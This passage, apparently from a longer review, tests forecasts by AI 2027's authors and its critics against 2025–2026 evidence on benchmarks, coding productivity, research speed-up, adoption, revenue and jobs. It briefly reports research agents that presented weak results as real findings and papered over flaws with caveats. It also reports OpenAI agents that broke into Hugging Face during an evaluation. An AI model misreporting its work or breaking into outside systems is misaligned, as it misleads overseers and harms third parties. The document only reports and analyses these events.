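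Anyone who forecasts a plateau has to say how high it will be as well as when it will begin. Lunt says that models are about as smart as a shrimp outside familiar patterns, while Lenthall-Cleary and his co-authors expect models to overtake most people before they plateau. Evidence from 2026 could therefore refute Lunt's forecast without refuting theirs.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

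The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient check on whether progress slowed. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and other fields. It does not simply average the scores, since 60% on a hard test means more than 60% on an easy one. Instead it estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit this curve:

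expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can link old benchmarks to new ones and keep measuring capability after models have mastered the old ones. The points on the capability scale have no natural unit, so the difference between two models means more than either model's level.

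The highest score was 125.8 in March 2023, set by GPT-4, and 150 in August 2025, set by GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a high of 167 in September 2026. The gain of 17 points in 13 months is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

A plateau should have shown up in these scores. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. In the medium scenario, the speed-up from reasoning models is temporary. If the pace had fallen back to eight points a year after GPT-5, the best model in September 2026 would have scored about 159.

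In the medium scenario, GPT-6 is also a much smaller upgrade over GPT-5 than GPT-5 was over GPT-4. The total gain was smaller, at 17 points compared with 24. But the earlier gain took 29 months, so the gain per year was more than 50% larger after GPT-5 than before it.

These figures give AI 2027 only limited support. In the scenario, AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027. A steady gain of 14 to 16 points a year shows no sign of that yet, and is what we would expect if the existing trend simply continued.

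Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, show how fast models can improve on a single benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the best models.

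The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, even a perfect model might have scored only 58% on it, and the early score of 5% would be about 9% of the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

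### Whether benchmarks can persuade a critic who distrusts them

These high scores are about as likely on Lunt's and Ruthenis's views as on Kokotajlo's, so they are little evidence for either side. Lunt predicted that the media would praise models for doing well at exams and mathematical olympiads while the models stayed "very stupid". Ruthenis predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps", and mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, which did not yet include Tier 4, by the end of 2025.

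Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces errors that are peculiar to one test, such as a few faulty questions, but not errors that all the tests share. If AI companies train their models on problems that resemble test questions, or if most tests have answers that a computer can check, the ECI will overstate general ability however many tests go into it. Sceptics have a further reason to doubt FrontierMath results, since OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to many of the problems.

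The ECI is still good evidence against anyone who expected scores to level off. Lunt's position is harder to test because it concerns only what models can do without improvements in reasoning and agency. He wrote in a footnote that models were already plateauing in 2025 and that these improvements had "covered this up". Lifland objected that reasoning and staying on task look like general intelligence to him. The distinction also makes no difference to AI 2027, which depends on whether AI can do the research, whichever part of the system makes that possible.

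Evidence from outside benchmarks is more useful against this kind of doubt. A model cannot have memorised the proof of a previously unproved theorem, so the mathematical results are stronger evidence against Lunt's account than any exam score. The rising success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks also counts against his account, though a sceptic can reply that OpenAI graded itself and that much of this work is easy to check.

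There is hardly any evidence either way for jokes and business ideas, the examples Lunt uses most. Lifland thought it plausible in 2025 that AI had already told novel, funny jokes, and Lunt disagreed. An audience could compare new jokes by comedians and models without knowing which were which, and Lunt could say beforehand what result would change his mind.

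## The forecast that AI would barely speed up programming and AI research

AI 2027 and its critics differed clearly in their near-term forecasts of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, not counting gains from more computing power, according to the AI Futures Project. Lunt expected AI to add less than 25% to his own productivity as a programmer even at the end of 2027, and thought people who expected larger gains were "basically just mistaken". Marcus doubted that agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025.

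Lunt's forecast is about one programmer, while the 1.9 forecast is about research at the leading AI company. Writing code much faster doesn't necessarily mean that a programmer finishes many more products or that an AI company's discoveries speed up as much as its coding.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

Early experiments mostly found that AI helped programmers a lot, with speed-ups of 21% and 56% in two of them. But the tasks were artificial. In one experiment, people wrote a very basic web server, and a model's training data probably contains many similar examples.

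Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested real work instead. The METR team recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could seem more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

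Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%.

This result supports Lunt's suspicion that programmers overrate AI, at least for early 2025. It is weaker evidence about programming in general, because these developers knew their code unusually well and their projects had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help in other settings, and that later models might help in this one.

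METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time per task:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
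| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.22 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

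METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who valued AI highly. And some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their reported times were unreliable.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much these choices could matter. Under assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, it finds a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data overall. Missing tasks and developers could therefore make a large difference, but this estimate is still far below a doubling. Given the follow-up's results, Lunt's 25% remains plausible for open-source work in late 2025. Some sceptics still cite the original slowdown, but it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

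### More code, but not nearly as much more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review.

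By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to adjust for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

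The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly count some of the benefit of growing AI use as part of a general trend. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the median pull request had nearly doubled in length.

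Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain why METR found a slowdown among people working on mature projects.

The extra code gave reviewers more work. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread quickly. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, though this measure misses many kinds of defect. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because this company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects.

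In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all the tools in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

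| Measure of output | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have transformed programming if we measure only lines of code, but the gain in releases is close to Lunt's 25%. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of them. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people need more time to find them.

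On code output, Lunt's forecast was too low for the typical user of these tools, and people who expected a large increase were closer, though Lunt could object that most of the extra code is not worth much. On shipped software, he was closer than anyone who expected releases to grow as fast as code output. He also predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. His example of such a speedup came from AI 2027, in which making a game of 2025 quality takes a single month by July 2027. The evidence so far favours Lunt on this point, although GitHub releases leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

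### Why doubling coding speed does not double research speed

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the work on an AI research project and that the rest consists of choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI doubles the speed of coding and changes nothing else, a ten-week project loses two of its four weeks of coding and takes eight weeks. Research is then 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast. In general,

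total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s),

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is the speed-up on that share. The 40% is only an illustration, but the formula shows how much the remaining work matters. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still need six weeks, so research would be only 1.67 times as fast. To reach AI 2027's 1.9 by speeding up coding alone, coding would have to make up at least 47% of the work.

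Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same reasoning when they graded their scenario. Anthropic's survey of its technical staff had found a median coding uplift of 2. They wrote that this implied a much smaller uplift for AI research as a whole, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. AI can ease that limit somewhat, for example by catching a bug before it ruins an expensive run or by choosing a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Reaching the scenario's 1.9 therefore seems to require an AI that helps with decisions about experiments as well as with code.

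The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever AI has made faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, but without AI might never have thought it worth building. Measuring the speed-up on the new mix of tasks therefore overstates the benefit, while measuring it on the old mix misses valuable work that has only now become practical.

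METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. The value estimates are the better guide to research progress, and the highest is slightly above AI 2027's figure for the end of 2026.

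But METR's own trial gives good reason to distrust such answers. The survey's respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among open-source developers. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. Still, METR's employees, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

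Bottlenecks also affect AI 2027's forecast for the years after 2026, in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage of software production, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two could only be used in fixed proportions, and at any value below one, unlimited automation of one stage yields a limited overall gain. If AI research works similarly, the feedback loop will weaken unless AI also takes over the stages that hold it back. However, their estimate comes from ordinary software and doesn't measure how soon AI could take over those stages.

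### Agents that tried to do whole research projects

Judging what is worth finding out and whether the evidence is good enough may be among the hardest parts of research to automate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

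The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. They gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both projects ended with more than half of their model credit unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

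Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are critics of AI 2027, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it. They released much of the material so that other experts could judge it, and the failures they describe are specific enough to check.

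The results support the view that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026, but AI 2027 did not say it could. In the scenario, Agent-1 speeds up research while still failing at simple long tasks. An agent that does all the engineering could be very useful to a person who chooses the question and notices a bad dataset. In 2027, when the scenario has AI doing most of the research itself, this kind of test will better show which side is right.

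### What AI companies report about their own research

The strongest claims about AI speeding up AI research come from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share is much lower in the public code that outsiders can examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. That figure is probably too low, because AI use does not always leave a trace.

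Neither percentage measures a speed-up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests had a label attributing them to AI by the end of the study period, but the estimated gain in output was 1.46 times. If AI writes code that a person would have written almost as quickly, AI's share of the code can approach 100% while productivity hardly changes.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude can lead more of the work without the work being finished sooner. In September, the company reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

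OpenAI made a more concrete claim in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noted that the 81-page document on the models' capabilities and safety does not mention this contribution. Outsiders have little to check the claim against, though the omission doesn't show that it is false.

METR's November estimate, from which the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was multiplying Anthropic's overall pace of progress by 1.7, is the best evidence that AI research itself sped up. The 1.7 looks lower than the scenario's 1.9, but the 1.9 applies only to software research, or about half of AI progress. If the other half, from more computing power, continues at its old pace, the scenario's overall figure is

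0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.45.

A true value of 1.7 would therefore put Anthropic ahead of the scenario. But METR put the total pace at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI caused the same share of the speedup throughout that range, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by between about 1.2 and 2.4. The low end is near Lunt's figure for his own programming, and the high end is far above anything AI 2027 predicted for 2026.

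The critics were closer on research pace at the end of 2025, when even AI 2027's authors judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had forecast. By the end of 2026 the scenario was probably closer, at least for Anthropic, if METR's estimate is about right. Anthropic's September finding is some evidence against that estimate, although an acceleration that had only just begun would not yet have counted as sustained.

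Lunt also predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027, but he did not say how large an effect would be meaningful. If the 1.7 figure is right and lasts, he could defend the prediction only by arguing that an AI company working 70% faster because of its own models does not count as meaningful self-improvement.

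## AI as normal technology and the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast could still be right even if AI has made Anthropic's research 70% faster. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because people, firms and governments take that long to change how they work. They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Lunt's forecast, by contrast, depends on what models can do.

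Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared on 15 April 2025, coincidentally twelve days after AI 2027. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They also think that people can stay in control of AI. The essay attracted new interest in September 2025, after many people found GPT-5 disappointing. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people should not accept their thesis because of a weak model or reject it because of a breakthrough.

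### From a new method to a changed economy

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an advance in AI goes through four stages before it changes the economy, and that a different factor limits the speed of each. In his slides, Narayanan also pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
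| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products, such as AI code editors | Unreliable models; know-how that nobody has written down | Trials with professionals |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Habits; the time it takes to learn what can go wrong | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, and laws and norms change | Regulation; changes that many people have to make together | Economic statistics |

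The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars similarly improved by learning from data collected while driving, but this took more than two decades because each round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads.

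Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system, which the company Epic built to detect sepsis in hospital patients, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

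This is good evidence about systems that an institution has to buy and approve, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which a doctor can consult without anyone's permission. Even so, in an American Medical Association survey that the guide cites, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% in 2023.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its estimate that adoption will take decades mainly on the history of electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors in buildings laid out for steam. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

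### What the thesis implied for 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, but they describe the account in "AI as Normal Technology" as their median outcome. They told the AI 2027 team that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. The thresholds below are therefore a reconstruction of what their view implied for the near term, and Narayanan and Kapoor might have chosen different ones.

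| What to expect by the end of 2026 if AI is a normal technology | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| Many people have tried AI, but it takes up a small share of working hours | AI in use during a third or more of all working hours |
| Firms adopt AI faster than they profit from it | Profits from AI spreading as fast as its use |
| Adoption differs widely between sectors, and safety-critical work comes last | Hospitals or courts letting language models make decisions alone on a large scale |
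| The economy grows at about its usual rate | A jump in growth with no other obvious cause |

None of these expectations is very bold, and the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 are only about 4% of the 40 years that electricity took.

### How many firms and people use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they did, and by late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then began asking a broader question. The share of firms answering yes to it rose from about 18% at first to about 22% by July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

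These numbers don't show that adoption rose sixfold in three years, because the survey question changed. The old question was about using AI to produce goods or services, while the new one covers any business function. A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements should answer no to the first and yes to the second. If the two series were joined, adoption would appear to almost double when the wording changed, even if no firm had done anything differently.

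The growth within each series is still informative. AI use rose by about three percentage points a year in the old series and about six in the new one. At six points a year, half of US firms would be using AI by about 2031, which is faster than electricity spread but still gradual. The survey counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 50,000, so it could miss very heavy use by a few large companies.

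McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) covers large companies better. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, the survey relies on what managers say, and the firms that reported an effect could be earning much more from AI than before.

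Consumers have adopted AI faster than firms. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because two months is too short for people to change how they work. They added that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users a year later. That example was selective, because OpenAI had already announced 700 million weekly users in August 2025, before they used it. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million in February 2026.

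"AI as Normal Technology" is more convincing when it argues that user numbers don't show how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran that survey, later put the share at 4.1% for November 2024 and 5.7% for August 2025. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, as the original estimate assumed, the economy gains about 1.4%. That would be a large effect for such a new technology, but far from a transformation of the economy.

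Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples can be read as evidence for or against slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 then automated the choice of when to use reasoning, and use rose dramatically. They see this as a success for product design, the second stage in their account. It also shows that a product change can remove a barrier almost at once for hundreds of millions of people, without requiring them to learn anything.

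### Whether AI is spreading faster than the computer and the internet

About 55% of US adults were using generative AI three years after its first mass-market product, according to Bick and his co-authors. The figures at the same point were about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and that adoption has been speeding up from one technology to the next.

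Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both claims. A personal computer was expensive, and someone who bought one probably used it for hours, while trying a chatbot costs nothing. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects the comparison with computers and instead compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, all of which became widely used within years. It also objects that surveys of adults miss some of the heaviest individual users and the companies that build AI into their own software. The objection about surveys is the stronger one. Social media is a poor comparison because, unlike a chatbot, a social network is of little use until your friends join.

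Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people once had time to get used to a technology before they could afford it, whereas a new AI capability is available to everyone the day it comes out. They think this speeds up diffusion slightly but makes it feel dramatically faster, because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI. "Slightly" is a guess, and the consumer figures suggest a larger effect on how many people start using AI. There is much less evidence that immediate availability speeds up the reorganisation of firms.

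### Revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic

The strongest evidence against slow diffusion is how much customers are paying. The table shows each company's run rate.

| Company | Date | Run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
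| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

The newest figures are the least certain. Axios reported OpenAI's $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, less than seven weeks after The Business Times reported $40 billion. Sales probably didn't grow that fast, so the two figures may measure different things, or the earlier one may have been out of date. Reuters reported Anthropic's $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

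The companies' own statements show extraordinary growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first months of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026).

AI 2027 forecast a run rate of $55 billion for the leading company at the end of 2026. If the unnamed sources are right, both companies passed that level months early. Narayanan and Kapoor made no revenue forecast, but someone who had read only their essay would probably have expected much lower revenue.

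Between late 2025 and July 2026, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22%, a factor of 1.2, while Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by a factor of about seven. If Anthropic's customer numbers had grown only as fast as AI use among US firms, its average customer would be spending nearly six times as much. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic also won customers from rivals and sold to firms abroad. Still, most of the growth seems to come from customers who were already using AI and now use far more of it.

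Programming accounts for much of this heavy use. AI spreads unusually easily among programmers because they can test the results and already work with software all day. The company that He and colleagues studied also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, which few employers would do for accountants or nurses. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that AI would affect different sectors on different timescales, so rapid growth in one sector's AI use doesn't contradict them.

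"AI as Normal Technology" holds that adoption should be judged by intensity of use, and spending is a better measure of intensity than a survey of whether people have used AI lately. Revenue is therefore harder to dismiss than user numbers. By that standard, AI has spread through programming in about two years. But the two companies' combined run rate, at most about $135 billion, is only around 0.1% of world output. Revenue refutes the idea that diffusion is slow everywhere, but not the forecast that the whole economy will take decades to change.

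### The critics and the replies

In *Lab vs. Life*, the technology writer Steve Newman reduces the thesis to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. He adds that the thesis also depends on people choosing to keep supervising AI even when it becomes tempting to stop.

Newman suggests two reasons adoption could be faster than the thesis implies. Firms had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a capable AI might adapt to existing jobs. Start-ups that ignore the usual rules could also take customers from cautious firms, much as Uber took them from taxi companies. So far there is more evidence for the first possibility, at least in programming, where agents work with the same files and tools as people.

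Newman's reading shows why the thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is as much a prescription as a prediction. If governments keep humans in charge of AI by law, adoption will be slow partly because they followed the prescription.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that adoption is slow because of institutions, not because of AI itself. A technology that can replace human thought might take 50 years to spread and still be unlike anything before it. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't challenge the forecast about timing.

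Scott Alexander replied for the AI 2027 team in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that AI will spread slowly. He disagrees with them most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps designing better AI. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the lab. A better-designed model still can't run a drug trial without patients or change a law. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic should therefore lower their confidence somewhat, though it doesn't refute them.

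Their writing in 2026 has mostly extended the argument to particular cases. In February, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, to argue that AI won't automatically make it cheaper to get what you want from a lawyer. US rules restrict legal work by non-lawyers, and judges and clients still need time to read what AI has written. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce documents more cheaply, each may produce more of them. Similarly, when records became digital, documents were easier to search, but there were far more of them to fight over.

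The argument is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to refute. Low adoption among lawyers would fit the thesis because it shows slow diffusion, and near-universal adoption would fit it too if legal costs stayed the same, because AI still wouldn't have had much impact. Only cheaper results for clients would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor included this last stage from the start, so they haven't changed their criteria to protect the thesis.

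In May, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy but not about safety. Thompson noted that US growth had been about average, which fits the last row of the expectations above. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. They rely instead on society becoming better at defending itself.

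Narayanan and Kapoor had also written in the guide that the risks of AI arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. The events of July 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were taking part in an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, but that would mean an AI company can cause harm outside the company before any customer has adopted the model.

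### Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that data could refute fairly soon. They predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that the best humans are already near the limit. They also predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

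*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. That is premature for the prediction about forecasting. The paper cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the institute's trend continues, the models will match those forecasters by mid-2027, but AI would have to be clearly better than them to refute the prediction.

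The evidence on persuasion is more damaging. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this type of result. They wrote that giving up a £20 bonus to charity is a weak test because people often give willingly. Their objection is reasonable, and the result does not contradict the exact wording of their prediction, but it does count against the broader view that humans are near the limit of persuasion.

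### Whether near-term data can refute the thesis

The core of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. In their guide, they call this "almost tautological" and see that as a strength, because most people should accept such a weak claim. But no adoption figure from 2026 could refute it, so it deserves little credit when events agree with it.

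The claim that change will take decades can be proved wrong, but the data up to 2026 are weak evidence for choosing between it and AI 2027. In AI 2027, a single company uses AI to speed up its own research, and the rest of the economy doesn't have to adopt much AI before superintelligence arrives. The 2026 facts, that a fifth of US firms use AI and economic growth is ordinary, are therefore about equally likely under both views.

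Revenue helps a little in deciding between the normal-technology view and AI 2027. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a supporter of the normal-technology view had given a 15% chance that two AI companies would each pass $55 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and a supporter of AI 2027 had given 45%. That outcome would favour AI 2027 by three to one, but it would be stronger evidence about demand for AI in 2026 than about how long the rest of the economy will take to change.

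Better tests will come if AI becomes much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when agents cross the capability thresholds for transforming particular fields, and they accept that this would test their claims about other barriers much more severely. Once AI could do nearly all of an insurer's work, it would be strong evidence for slow diffusion if most insurers were still run much as before five years later. The comparison with electricity would look very weak if most had handed the work over to AI within a year. MacAskill and Moll's bet on explosive growth tests the same disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

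## Forecasts of job losses and the employment data

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring change over decades, while AI 2027 describes change within months, but both imply similar things about jobs in 2025 and 2026. Narayanan expects AI to decimate a few professions over decades. In most others, he expects it to assist people, whose work will increasingly consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, "probably less than 5%", but that many jobs would change as people took up new tools.

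*AI 2027* predicts that in late 2026 the "job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil". In its scenario, AI can by then do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs and check their work earn a great deal.

| Forecast | Workers concerned | Period | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | The whole workforce | 2025 | AI replacing one worker in ten |
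| Narayanan | Most professions | Decades | Mass replacement in many professions within a few years |
| *AI 2027* | Junior software engineers | Late 2026 | An ordinary or growing market for them |

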